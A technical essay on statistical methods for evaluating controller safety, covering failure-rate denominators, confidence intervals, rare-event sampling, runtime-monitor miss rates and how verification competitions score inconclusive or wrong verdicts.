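A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, which can be counted in episodes, control steps or hours of driving. The ACC log from earlier contains 3,000 episodes of 5 s each, or 150,000 control steps, or about 4.2 hours of simulated driving. The car breaks the distance rule in 15 episodes. The silent monitor raises an alarm in 100 episodes, but raises none in two of the 15 episodes with failures.

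| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 15 / 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Hours | 15 / 4.17 | 3.6 per hour |
| Control steps | 15 / 150,000 | 0.01% |
| Alarm-free episodes | 2 / 2,900 | 0.07% |

All four rates are correct, but the hourly one is easy to misread. Every episode begins with the lead car braking, so the log contains 720 braking events per hour. If a real car encounters such braking twice an hour, a failure rate of 0.5% per event means one failure in 100 hours. The rate per alarm-free episode is much lower than the rate per episode because it excludes the 13 failures that had an alarm. This lower rate describes the car's safety only if the fallback prevents all 13 failures.

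The rate per control step also depends on what counts as a failure. If each violation lasts one second and every step of it counts as a failure, there are 150 failures and the rate rises to 0.1%. Treating these steps as independent would give an uncertainty of about ±16%, but they come from only 15 episodes, so the uncertainty is about ±50%. An interval should therefore be based on the number of independent episodes, whatever unit the rate is in.

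*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that rejects high-level driving commands that would make a mission fail, such as a route that skips a required checkpoint. The paper uses several denominators, reporting success per run, false rejections per feasible command and late detections per failed run. The false-rejection rates range from 1% to 11%, depending on how far ahead the monitor predicts. The success rates and fallback counts are all multiples of one sixth, so each setting probably had only six runs, with roughly 100 commands in total. With so few runs, the differences between settings may be due to chance.

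### Three ways to compute an interval

Let k be the number of failures in n independent episodes, p̂ = k/n the observed failure rate and p the true rate. The coverage of a method for computing 95% intervals is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains p. The method is sound if its coverage is at least 95% for every possible p.

Most textbooks begin with the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

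The formula assumes that observed rates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve, and it estimates the curve's width from p̂. With few failures, both the assumption and the estimate are unreliable. If there are no failures, the interval is 0% ± 0%. For a controller that fails in 0.5% of episodes, this happens in 22% of experiments with 299 episodes, and the interval contains the true rate about 78% of the time instead of 95%.

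Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?* that many other methods have insufficient coverage in small samples or reach the stated level only on average over all values of p. Such an average is of little use for a safety test, because high coverage at a failure rate of 40% can hide low coverage at 0.4%. They do accept the Wilson interval with a continuity correction. In a later paper with Budde and Hartmanns, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), they found that its coverage can fall slightly short when p is close to 0 or 1, as it is in most safety tests.

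The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", is sound for every p. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. In formulas,

lower limit = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, available in spreadsheets as BETA.INV. The lower limit is 0 if no episode fails, and the upper limit is 1 if all of them do.

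The Okamoto bound is also sound and needs no special functions:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²), so a precision of ±0.01 requires 18,445 episodes. The Clopper-Pearson interval requires at most 9,701 for the same precision, with the maximum occurring when half of the episodes fail.

| Data | Wald | Clopper-Pearson | Okamoto |
|---|---|---|---|
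| 15 failures in 3,000 episodes | 0.25% to 0.75% | 0.28% to 0.82% | 0% to 3.0% |
| 1 missed failure in 20 | 0% to 15% | 0.1% to 25% | 0% to 35% |
| 0 failures in 36 runs | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9.7% | 0% to 23% |

The Okamoto bound performs worst when failures are rare, because for a given number of episodes its confidence interval is equally wide however low the observed failure rate is. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 150 million failure-free episodes with the Okamoto bound, compared with 29,956 with the exact method.

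These intervals divide the 5% error between their two ends. If only the upper limit matters, evaluators can assign the full 5% to that end, which lowers the limit for 15 failures in 3,000 episodes from 0.82% to 0.77%. They should state which version they use.

### What existing tools use

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers, which are statistical verifiers that sample runs of a formal model.

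| Setting | Tools that estimate probabilities | With a proven sound method | Of these, with Okamoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fixes the number of runs | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| User fixes the precision | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Only two of the eight tools in the first row, and none of the ten in the second, used a method that was both sound and efficient. Two of the ten use a method by Chen that appears sound in practice but lacks a full proof. The researchers have since changed their own tool, modes, to use the exact interval by default.

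The second setting is harder because many tools check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. An interval's width depends on the observed rate, so this rule tends to stop when the observed rate happens to be extreme. The Wald interval has zero width after one safe episode, so a tool with no minimum number of runs would stop there and report a failure rate of zero. The exact interval also loses its guarantee under this rule. UPPAAL SMC, for example, uses the exact interval in both settings, but its results are sound only when the user fixes the number of runs. Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance from the worst case. An alternative that needs fewer runs allocates part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate, then uses that estimate to calculate how many more runs are needed.

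They also calculated coverage for 50 runs at a stated confidence of 90%. Coverage fell below 90% for many values of the true failure rate p with the Wald interval, but never with the exact or Okamoto interval. For example, when p is 2%, 36% of such experiments contain no failures, so the Wald interval's coverage is only about 63%.

In another experiment, Budde and colleagues estimated averages, such as a mean cost, rather than probabilities. On 44 benchmark problems, they computed a 95% interval from 1,000 runs and repeated this 5,000 times. Coverage of the normal interval, which is the Wald method applied to averages, was clearly too low on 10 problems, though never below 91%. When the tool stopped as soon as the interval was narrow enough, coverage was clearly too low on 16 problems and fell to 72% on one. Intervals for mean lead time or mean robustness would have the same problem. Intervals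 from Hoeffding's inequality, the general form of the Okamoto bound, were sound on every problem where the computation finished, but with a fixed precision it ran out of time on 39 of the 44.

### How many episodes a low bound needs

When no episode fails, the one-sided 95% bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A thousand episodes without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A test plan can also allow one failure, but it then needs more episodes to establish the same bound.

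| Bound to establish | Episodes if none may fail | Episodes if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The 29,956 simulated ACC episodes amount to only about 42 hours of driving. Bounding the failure rate at one per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous operation.

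A controller that barely meets the requirement will probably fail such a test. One whose true failure rate is half the bound has only a 22% chance of passing the failure-free plan. At a tenth of the bound, the chance is 74%.

The evaluator must choose the plan in advance. If the evaluator switches to the longer plan whenever the failure-free plan produces a failure, a controller whose true failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

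A few dozen runs can reveal a large difference between methods, but they can't show that a failure is very rare. In a small pilot experiment by Tsai and Hariri, a neural network trained by trial and error chose the driving commands, and each method had 36 runs. Mission success was 28% without a monitor and 75% with theirs, a difference far too large to blame on chance. For a method that checked only driving safety, they report a mission-fault detection rate of 0.00 ± 0.00. The published uncertainties match the Wald formula, which gives zero width whenever the observed rate is zero. The true rate probably is zero here, since that method doesn't check missions. But if a car had completed 36 runs without a crash, reporting a crash rate of 0.00 ± 0.00 would be badly misleading, because the data could only show that the rate is below 8%.

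### Why missed failures are harder to count

A monitor's missed-failure rate is the fraction of failing episodes it misses, so episodes without a failure, which make up most of the log, don't help estimate it. In the ACC example, the monitor missed two of 15 failures, which gives an exact interval of 2% to 40%. Even one miss in 20 failures would give an interval of 0.1% to 25%.

To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in less than 1% of episodes, 299 episodes without a failure are enough. To show with the same confidence that a monitor misses less than 1% of failures, it must catch 299 failures in a row. A safer controller fails less often, so testing its monitor takes more episodes. If the controller fails in 0.5% of episodes, collecting 299 failures takes about 60,000 episodes. If the designers improve it until it fails in only 0.01% of episodes, collecting them takes about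 three million.

One remedy is to cause failures on purpose. Tsai and Hariri injected a fault into every run of their main experiment, so more than half of the 108 runs failed without a monitor. They analyzed 30 runs that failed even with the monitor and found that it had detected the problem late or not at all in nine of them. The exact interval for this rate is 15% to 49%.

Even that interval may be too narrow. All eight counts in the table of failure causes are multiples of three, and the experiment used three random seeds, so runs that differed only in their seed may often have ended the same way. If so, the 30 failures amount to about ten independent ones, and three misses in ten give an interval of 7% to 65%.

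### Rare-event sampling

Rare-event sampling produces more failures by drawing dangerous episodes more often than they would normally occur and then correcting for this. In its most common form, importance sampling, each episode gets a weight:

weight = probability under the intended distribution / probability under the sampling distribution

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing episodes' weights divided by the number of all episodes.

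Suppose an engineer is testing the ACC controller that fails only when the lead car starts in the first metre of its range and the ego car in the last 10 cm of its range. The engineer suspects a somewhat larger region, the first 2 m and the last 20 cm, which contains 2% of normal episodes, and runs 1,000 episodes, half of them from this region. Episodes inside it have a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and those outside have a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. About a quarter of the 500 episodes inside fail, so the estimated failure rate is 125 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.5%. Ordinary sampling would produce only about five failures in 1,000 episodes and need about 30 times as many episodes for the same precision.

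This precision applies only to the failures that the engineer suspected. Suppose the controller also fails in 0.1% of episodes outside the region, which raises the true rate to about 0.6%. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 episodes outside the region fails, in which case the estimate stays near 0.5% and its uncertainty is misleadingly small. If one fails, it counts as much as 49 failures inside the region and raises the estimate to 0.7%.

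Budde and colleagues show the same effect with a very large value that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. A nominal 95% interval from 500 runs had only 39% coverage because most sets of 500 runs never included the large value. They note that rare-event methods can produce unbounded values, and that no method can guarantee coverage for an unknown distribution without a bound.

In the ACC example, applying the exact method separately inside and outside the region still gives a sound upper bound. With 125 failures inside and none outside, the combined 95% upper bound is about 1.3%, and more than half of it comes from the outside episodes. Five failures in 1,000 ordinary episodes would give a smaller upper bound of about 1.0%. Rare-event sampling gives a much better estimate of a known weakness but can give a looser upper bound on the overall failure rate.

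Weights also affect the missed-failure rate. Suppose the monitor misses ten of the 125 failures inside the region and the only failure outside it. It has missed 11 of 126 failures, or 9%. If each failure is weighted by how often it would occur in normal operation, the rate is 34%, mostly because of the one failure outside the region.

Readers can only judge such results if the report includes:

- both probability distributions, and the reason for choosing the second;
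- the number of failures before weighting;
- the smallest and largest weights among the failing episodes, and the largest weight that any episode could have had;
- the share of the estimate that comes from the heaviest failing episode;
- the interval method, and the bound on the weights that it assumes.

Splitting, another form of rare-event sampling, copies an episode when it comes close to a violation and continues each copy with fresh randomness. If there are ten copies, each carries a tenth of the original episode's weight. The copies share the same beginning, so they have to count as one group when calculating the interval.

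### An upper bound of zero despite ten violations

The falsification tool Part-X (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) also estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement, but it doesn't weight its samples. It divides the space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process in each, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. It labels a box as violating or satisfying if the predictions are clear enough and splits the remaining boxes further. The "falsification volume" is the share of the input space where the model predicts a violation.

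Part-X worked well on an aircraft benchmark with three inputs. At a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, it estimated a failure volume of 0.0687%, compared with 0.0679% from uniform sampling. At 2,350 feet, none of its 50 runs found a violation, and it gave an upper bound of about 5 in 100 million. Each run used at most 5,000 simulations. Counting alone would need about 62 million failure-free episodes to give such a bound, so the bound depends mostly on the assumption that robustness changes smoothly between tested inputs. That assumption is plausible at this altitude, because the aircraft stayed at least 11 feet above the ground in every simulation.

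Part-X's bounds on the failure rate seem to have been wrong for AT52 in the 2026 competition. AT52 requires a car that shifts into second gear to stay in it for at least 2.5 s. With the second, prescribed input format, Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, yet Khandait and colleagues list both its lower and upper bounds as zero. Uniform random sampling also found a violation in all ten trials, after about 74 simulations on average. That is ten violations in about 741 simulations, or 1.3%. The table makes the same comparison for other requirements on the car, all with the second input format. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

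| Requirement | Part-X, 95% bounds | Uniform sampling, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in first gear | 22% to 59% | 2% to 8% |
| Stay in second gear (AT52) | 0% to 0% | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| Engine speed | 12% to 28% | 3% to 9% |
| Car speed | 0% to 0.06% | 0% to 0.02% |

Only the bounds for car speed agree with uniform sampling. Part-X underestimated the violating share for second gear and overestimated it for first gear and engine speed.

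The way the bounds are calculated probably explains how an upper bound can be zero. In the paper by Pedrielli and colleagues, the published bounds match the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the estimates from the 50 runs, with negative values replaced by zero, so they measure how closely the runs agree. If all ten competition runs estimated a volume of zero, their average and standard deviation would both be zero, and so would the upper bound. The Wald interval has the same flaw when there are no failures, but here the runs did find violations.

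A run can find a violation and still estimate a volume of zero because the estimate comes from the fitted model rather than a count of violations. With throttle and brake each held constant for 5 s at a time, an input for AT52 has about 14 numbers, and 2,000 simulations cover that space only sparsely. The model may therefore treat each violation as an isolated point. Pedrielli and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

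Violations can exist even when a volume close to zero is correct. For CC4, a requirement on the five cars that chase one another, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero. Uniform sampling also found none in up to 15,000 simulations, so the violating share is probably below 0.02%. But CRLFal, which learns where to search, found violations in eight of ten trials.

The journal version, *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023), adds to the confusion by describing the result as the probability that violations exist but have not yet been discovered. This differs from a volume, because once a tool has found one violation, the probability that violations exist is 100%, however small the volume. A results table should therefore label the Part-X column "estimated share of the input space" and give the number of violations found next to it. If the upper bound is lower than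 a simple count supports, the table should flag it as an error.

### When deployment differs from the test

A change in conditions affects each rate differently.

| Rate | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Failures per episode | A different mix of starting points and disturbances |
| Failures per hour | The same, and how often such episodes occur |
| Missed failures per failure | A different mix of failures |
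| False alarms per safe episode | A different mix of safe episodes |
| Failures per alarm-free episode | Any change in failures, misses or false alarms |
| Violating share of the input space | Nothing, as long as the inputs' ranges and the system stay the same |

If 2% of real episodes start in the corner where the ACC controller fails, its failure rate per episode is 2%, even though that corner makes up 0.5% of the input space.

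The missed-failure rate can stay the same when failures become more common, as long as the mix of failure types doesn't change. Suppose ten of the 15 ACC failures develop slowly and five suddenly, and both missed failures are sudden. The monitor then misses none of the slow failures and 40% of the sudden ones, or 13% overall. If half of the failures on the road are sudden, it will miss 20% overall. Reporting the rate for each type lets readers recalculate the overall rate for a different mix, although the 40% is very uncertain because it is based on only five failures.

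Drivers may lose trust in a monitor even when its false-alarm and missed-failure rates are the same on the road as in the test. In the test, 13 of 100 alarms preceded a failure. If failures are ten times rarer on the road, only about 1.5% of alarms there will precede one.

Fault injection makes the gap between test and deployment failure rates especially large. Tsai and Hariri's monitored system failed in 27% of runs with an injected fault. If one real mission in 1,000 had such a fault, these failures would occur in about 0.03% of missions. The overall failure rate would also include failures in fault-free missions, which seem to have been tested in only six runs per setting.

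If the log contains each episode's starting point and disturbances, an evaluator can reweight the episodes for new conditions with the importance-sampling formula. The weights show how much the new estimate depends on a few episodes. Reweighting can't help with conditions that the test left out, such as wet roads when all the logged episodes took place on dry ones.

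## Counting inconclusive outcomes

The failure rates so far were calculated as if every episode ended either safe or in violation. But a proof attempt may run out of time, a log may break off or a monitor may lose its radar signal, which leaves the result inconclusive. Excluding such results from a table favours methods that readily stop without a verdict, while counting them as errors favours methods that return a verdict on too little evidence.

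### What each outcome says about safety

| Outcome | How it arises | What it says about safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" from a formal tool | The enclosing set touches the forbidden region | Nothing by itself, because the enclosing set may be too large |
| Timeout or lack of memory | The tool reaches a limit before it has an answer | Nothing, except about parts of the initial set already proved |
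| No violation found | A falsification tool uses up its simulations | Little, unless it drew the inputs at random |
| Unsupported benchmark | The tool can't handle the model or the specification | Nothing |
| Straddling interval | The permitted failure rate lies between the two bounds | The rate is probably somewhere in the interval |
| Abstention | A monitor lacks a reading or is outside the conditions it was built for | Nothing about the current state |
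| "?" from a monitor | The episode so far neither fulfils nor violates the specification | No violation has happened yet |

The 2026 neural-control results of Sasaki and colleagues include six failed proof attempts, but another tool proved the same claim in three of these cases. For example, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 s on the claim about the less robust double-pendulum controller. CROWN-Reach proved this claim in 67 s by splitting the initial set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes with 72 boxes. The other three attempts concern spacecraft docking and CartPole, which no tool has settled for the full initial set.

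None of the six is known to contain a violation, partly because tools tend to look for violations first. CORA starts with random simulations and attempts a proof only if all of them are safe. If a tool simulates 1,000 random starting points without a violation and then returns "unknown", the failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence for starting points drawn from the same distribution. The log should therefore include how many simulations the tool ran and how it chose them.

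A run that times out can also give a partial result. Suppose a tool splits the initial set into 1,024 equal boxes and has proved 1,000 of them safe when time runs out. If initial states are sampled uniformly, the failure rate is at most 24/1,024, or 2.3%.

A search that finds no violation is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because another method may still find one. On AFC33, a requirement on an engine's air-fuel mixture, Khandait and colleagues report no violations from uniform random sampling, ARIsTEO or ATheNA in ten trials each. FlexiFal found a violation in each of its ten trials, after an average of 170 simulations, and the reference checker confirmed these violations.

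More data can resolve an interval that straddles the limit. With 15 failures in 3,000 episodes, the 95% interval for the ACC controller's failure rate is 0.28% to 0.82%, so the result is inconclusive for a limit of 0.6%. If the observed rate stayed at 0.5%, it would take about 23,000 episodes to bring the upper bound below 0.6%. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, no number of episodes will settle the question reliably.

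The "?" verdict comes from a three-valued scheme common in runtime verification. A monitor outputs "true" if every possible continuation of the episode satisfies the specification, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. A log that breaks off at 3 s without a violation gets a "?" for the 5-second ACC claim, although it supports a 3-second claim.

For some specifications, the verdict can stay "?" however long the episode runs. If the car must keep its distance forever, a finite episode can refute the claim but never confirm it. If the car must eventually recover its distance after every violation, with no deadline, a finite episode can do neither. Adding a deadline solves the problem. A model of the cars' motion can also settle a verdict before the episode ends. If the ACC margin is 20 m with half a second left, a violation would require it to shrink at 40 m/s, which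 the equations of motion rule out for these cars.

### When a monitor abstains

How an evaluator counts abstentions can greatly change a monitor's score. Suppose the radar drops out in 200 of 3,000 ACC episodes, including 5 of the 15 that fail, and the monitor abstains in all 200. In the other 2,800 episodes, it gives a timely alarm for 9 of the 10 failures and raises 87 false alarms.

| Treatment of abstentions | Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate |
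|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1/10 = 10% | 87/2,790 = 3.1% |
| Counted as alarms | 1/15 = 7% | 282/2,985 = 9.4% |
| Counted as silence | 6/15 = 40% | 87/2,985 = 2.9% |

When the monitor abstains, the abstention counts as an alarm if the fallback takes over and as no alarm if the learned controller keeps driving. Leaving abstentions out matches neither case, and it hides that failures were more common when the radar was down.

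### Recounting the 2026 control results

The 12 neural-control benchmarks contain 23 instances because some have several controllers or starting conditions. The counts below come from the tools' results tables. "Settled" means verified or falsified.

| Tool | Listed | Settled | Share of listed | Share of all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | 6 | 6 | 100% | 26% |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 21 | 95% | 91% |
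| CORA | 23 | 21 | 91% | 91% |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 15 | 88% | 65% |

The tool immrax comes first by share of listed instances but last by share of all instances, where CORA and CROWN-Reach tie. The organisers don't rank the tools, but readers of such tables probably will.

The share of listed instances also depends on which failures a team lists. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. JuliaReach cannot verify the benchmark's standard controller, according to the text, but its results table has no row for that controller. Including it lowers JuliaReach's share from 15 of 17 (88%) to 15 of 18 (83%). There is no information on whether immrax's developers tried any of its 17 missing instances.

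Two of the settled results have caveats. CORA's CartPole proof covers only a reduced initial set, and without it CORA's share of all instances falls to 87%. immrax's attitude-control result has conflicting verdicts in the table and the text. The table's "falsified" may be right, since the report's closing discussion names this benchmark as one where immrax's continuous feedback can change the outcome, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had also reported a disparity there in 2025. However, the 2026 text gives no counterexample for it, though it gives one for the pendulum. The result counts as settled under either verdict, but it isn't clear which is correct.

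Counting instances gives a lot of weight to VerticalCAS, the aircraft benchmark, because it supplies eight of the 23 instances. JuliaReach settled four of those eight in 0.02 s in total, and each counts as much as the quadrotor, which took CROWN-Reach almost an hour. If every benchmark is weighted equally, CORA scores 88%, CROWN-Reach 83%, JuliaReach 67% and immrax 35%. Without the reduced CartPole proof, CORA drops to 79%, behind CROWN-Reach.

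### Averages over successes only

Khandait and colleagues report the mean and median number of simulations for successful trials only. On CC4, a requirement on the five chasing cars, ATheNA found a violation in one of ten trials, after 557 simulations. ForeSee found violations in eight of ten trials, after an average of 523 simulations. The averages are almost the same, but the difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

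The average over successful trials is misleading because it excludes every trial that would have needed more than the limit of 1,500 simulations. Suppose each simulation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a violation. A tool then needs 1,000 simulations on average to find one, but about 78% of trials succeed within the limit, and those average 569. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the tool needs 10,000 simulations on average, but the 14% of trials that succeed average 731. The reported average therefore rises by less than a third when the search needs ten times as many simulations.

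Some entries in the tables seem to include the failures after all. One entry for CC4 lists a single success with a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500, but the mean and median of a single value must be equal. The numbers fit exactly if the success took 373 simulations and the nine failures count as 1,500 each. Similarly, ConBO-LS's entry for the car-speed requirement lists five successes and a mean of 1,131.7, which can't be the average of five whole numbers but can be the average of ten. Comparing these entries with the success-only averages of other tools makes ConBO-LS look slower than it was.

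Averaging run times over only the settled instances also penalises tools that solve hard problems. CROWN-Reach took 178 s on average across its 21 settled instances. Without the quadrotor, the average would be 13 s, so CROWN-Reach would have looked 13 times faster if it had failed to complete that proof.

### Penalised averages and curves

A failed trial still contains information, because a tool that finds nothing in 1,500 simulations would have needed more than 1,500. Statisticians call such data censored. One simple way to include a censored trial is to give it a fixed value. PAR-1 counts it as the limit, and PAR-2 counts it as twice the limit. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for solvers of problems with yes-or-no variables, switched to a PAR-2 ranking this year.

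A third option is to divide all the simulations used, including those in failed trials, by the number of successes. This estimates how many simulations a user would need to find a violation by restarting the tool after each failure. On CC4, ATheNA had one success, which took 557 simulations, and nine failed trials of 1,500 simulations each, so the estimate is 557 + 9 × 1,500 = 14,057.

| Tool on CC4 | Successes in ten trials | Mean over successes | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | Simulations per success |
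|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATheNA | 1 | 557 | 1,406 | 2,756 | 14,057 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 523 | 718 | 1,018 | 898 |
| CRLFal | 8 | 44 | 335 | 635 | 69 |

CRLFal stopped each trial after 100 simulations, but the PAR columns use the common limit of 1,500 and so count simulations it never ran. The last column uses the actual numbers, which is fairer here. ATheNA's figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single success.

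The choice between PAR-1 and PAR-2 is arbitrary, and it can decide a close ranking. A curve of the number of instances solved against the budget avoids this choice. Kaulen and colleagues print such curves for VNN-COMP under the name "cactus plots". SV-COMP (2026), a competition for tools that verify ordinary software, publishes a version based on scores. For the 2026 neural-control results, the curve has these values:

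| Time per instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 s | 18 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| 100 s | 19 | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| 1,000 s | 21 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

CORA is ahead at 10 s, but CROWN-Reach has caught up by 100 s. An engineer who reruns the proof after every change to the controller might care most about the second row, while someone verifying a final version might care most about the last row.

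The ranking by average time depends on whether unsolved instances are included. Over settled instances only, immrax is fastest at 6 s, followed by CORA at 34 s, JuliaReach at 61 s and CROWN-Reach at 178 s. Under PAR-2, with an assumed one-hour limit and missing instances counted as unsolved, CORA ranks first (658 s), followed by CROWN-Reach (788 s), JuliaReach (2,544 s) and immrax (5,323 s). Without the reduced CartPole proof, CORA's PAR-2 average rises to 961 s and CROWN-Reach ranks first.

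A curve can also show where each tool's data end. On CC4, CRLFal had eight successes within 100 simulations. Its trials stopped before 1,500, so its count there could be anywhere from eight to ten. Its curve should therefore end at 100 and not continue as a flat line.

### What scoring rules reward

A scoring rule determines how sure a tool must be before answering pays off. Suppose a correct verdict earns c points, a wrong one costs w points and "unknown" earns nothing. A tool that is right with probability p gains from answering if

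p × c > (1 − p) × w, or p > w / (c + w).

| Rule | Correct | Unknown | Wrong | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown as zero, no penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Unknown as failure | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Equal penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | 10 | 0 | −150 | 93.75% |

Under the top two rules, a tool gains nothing by reporting "unknown" instead of guessing. Counting "unknown" as a failure rewards guessing as much as having no penalty at all. Treating every unproved controller as unsafe is reasonable when deciding whether to deploy it, but the same rule in a competition would favour unsound tools.

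VNN-COMP's heavy penalty is much better, but it works only if someone notices the error. Ladner and colleagues write that the correct answer is generally not known in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If nobody finds one, a wrong "holds" earns ten points. If the organisers detect only half of the wrong "holds" verdicts, a tool can expect to gain points by answering "holds" once it is more than 87.5% certain.

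Benchmarks with known answers make wrong verdicts more likely to be detected. The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU consists of neural networks translated from 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none. In 2025, every SoundnessBench instance contained a counterexample that is hard to find with standard attacks, so any "holds" verdict on it probably came from a bug.

The penalty also depends on what counts as a counterexample. In 2025, some inputs violated the specification on one computer but not on another because of rounding. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). Only fifth and sixth place swapped in the final ranking. But according to Kaulen and colleagues, a tolerance of one millionth raised the number of wrong results for one tool, SobolBox, from 55 to 437.

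SobolBox's total score fell surprisingly little, from 593 to 529. The tolerance turned 382 of its "holds" verdicts from correct to wrong, and each change took away 160 points, or about 61,000 in total. VNN-COMP scales each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The best tool settled 2,575 instances in total, so no benchmark can have been worth more than 25,750 points before scaling, and SobolBox should have lost at least 237 scaled points. Presumably it lost fewer because a benchmark's score can't go below zero, although the published rules don't mention this.

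Such a floor would weaken the penalty on hard benchmarks, where it matters most. A tool that expects to settle 5 of 100 instances, for 50 points, could guess "holds" on the other 95. It would lose at most those 50 points and might earn hundreds.

Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026. A counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. If it violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that answered "holds". Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn ten points. The rule protects tool developers from rounding errors they can't control. In a safety comparison, such an instance should count as inconclusive.

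Scaling scores by benchmark encourages developers to support many benchmarks. With no tolerance, NNV scored higher than nnenum in 2025 (796 against 740), although it settled fewer instances (1,101 against 1,596). NNV took part in 15 benchmarks and nnenum in 11.

The rule also doesn't account for how strong a guarantee is. For large networks, NNV's 2025 version included a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. A correct "holds" from that method scores the same as one from a proof. Under the rules, submitting it is the right decision when it is more than 93.75% likely to be correct, but the two kinds of verdict belong in separate tables.

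VNN-COMP's rule would be a poor fit for a statistical verifier. At 95% confidence, a verifier may be wrong in up to 5% of cases, so its worst-case average would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2 points per verdict. At 90% confidence, that average would be −6, even though the verifier's error rate would still be within its stated limit. Comparing the number of errors with the number allowed at that confidence level makes more sense. In 100 independent tests at 95% confidence, a sound verifier would make 11 or more errors only about 1% of the time.

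### A common outcome table

Any single score depends on how inconclusive outcomes are counted, so a comparison should first publish the number of outcomes in each category. The categories below fit all three families of methods. For the monitor, the claim being assessed is that the monitored system stays within its limits on failures and false alarms.

| Outcome | Formal tool | Statistical verifier | Monitor with fallback |
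|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Proof of the full claim | Upper bound is below the limit | Both upper bounds are below their limits |
| Refuted | Confirmed counterexample | Lower bound is above the limit | Either lower bound is above its limit |
| Settled for an altered claim | Smaller initial set or different control timing | Different distribution | Different sensors or fallback |
| Inconclusive: precision | Enclosing set is too large | Interval straddles the limit | Interval straddles a limit |
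| Inconclusive: resources | Timeout or lack of memory | Simulations end before the planned number | Checks take longer than a control step |
| Inconclusive: data | Counterexample holds only within a tolerance | Episodes break off | Abstentions or "?" verdicts leave the rates open |
| Not attempted | Unsupported, or nobody ran it | No simulator or distribution | Required sensor is missing |
| Wrong | Confirmed counterexample to a proof | More errors than the stated confidence permits | Independent checker contradicts the counts |

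An empty cell in the falsification tables can mean that the tool doesn't support the requirement or that nobody ran the experiment. These cases should have separate entries where possible. FalCAuN, for instance, can't handle requirements with very short time limits such as 0.05 s. In other cases, the participants didn't take the time to set up the experiment. Even a filled cell may not represent a separate experiment. CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only with the prescribed input format, and the table for freely shaped inputs contains copies of those results.

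Applied to the 23 neural-control instances, the categories give these counts:

| Outcome | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 13 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuted | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Settled for an altered claim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Inconclusive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Not attempted, or not reported | 0 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Known to be wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The altered claims are CORA's on CartPole, which uses a smaller set; JuliaReach's on the unicycle benchmark, which assumes a constant disturbance; and all of immrax's, which assume continuous feedback. JuliaReach's inconclusive results include one for the navigation controller that its own table omits. Sasaki and colleagues attribute three of the six inconclusive results (CORA's on docking and JuliaReach's on docking and the quadrotor) to a lack of precision and give no specific cause for the other three.

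The zeros in the last row are weak evidence that the proofs are right. The tools that used the prescribed control timing never contradicted one another, but no second tool confirmed CORA's CartPole proof, for example. The repeatability evaluation can show that a tool gives the same verdict when rerun, but a bug would usually produce the same wrong verdict both times.

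## A worked comparison of three methods on one controller

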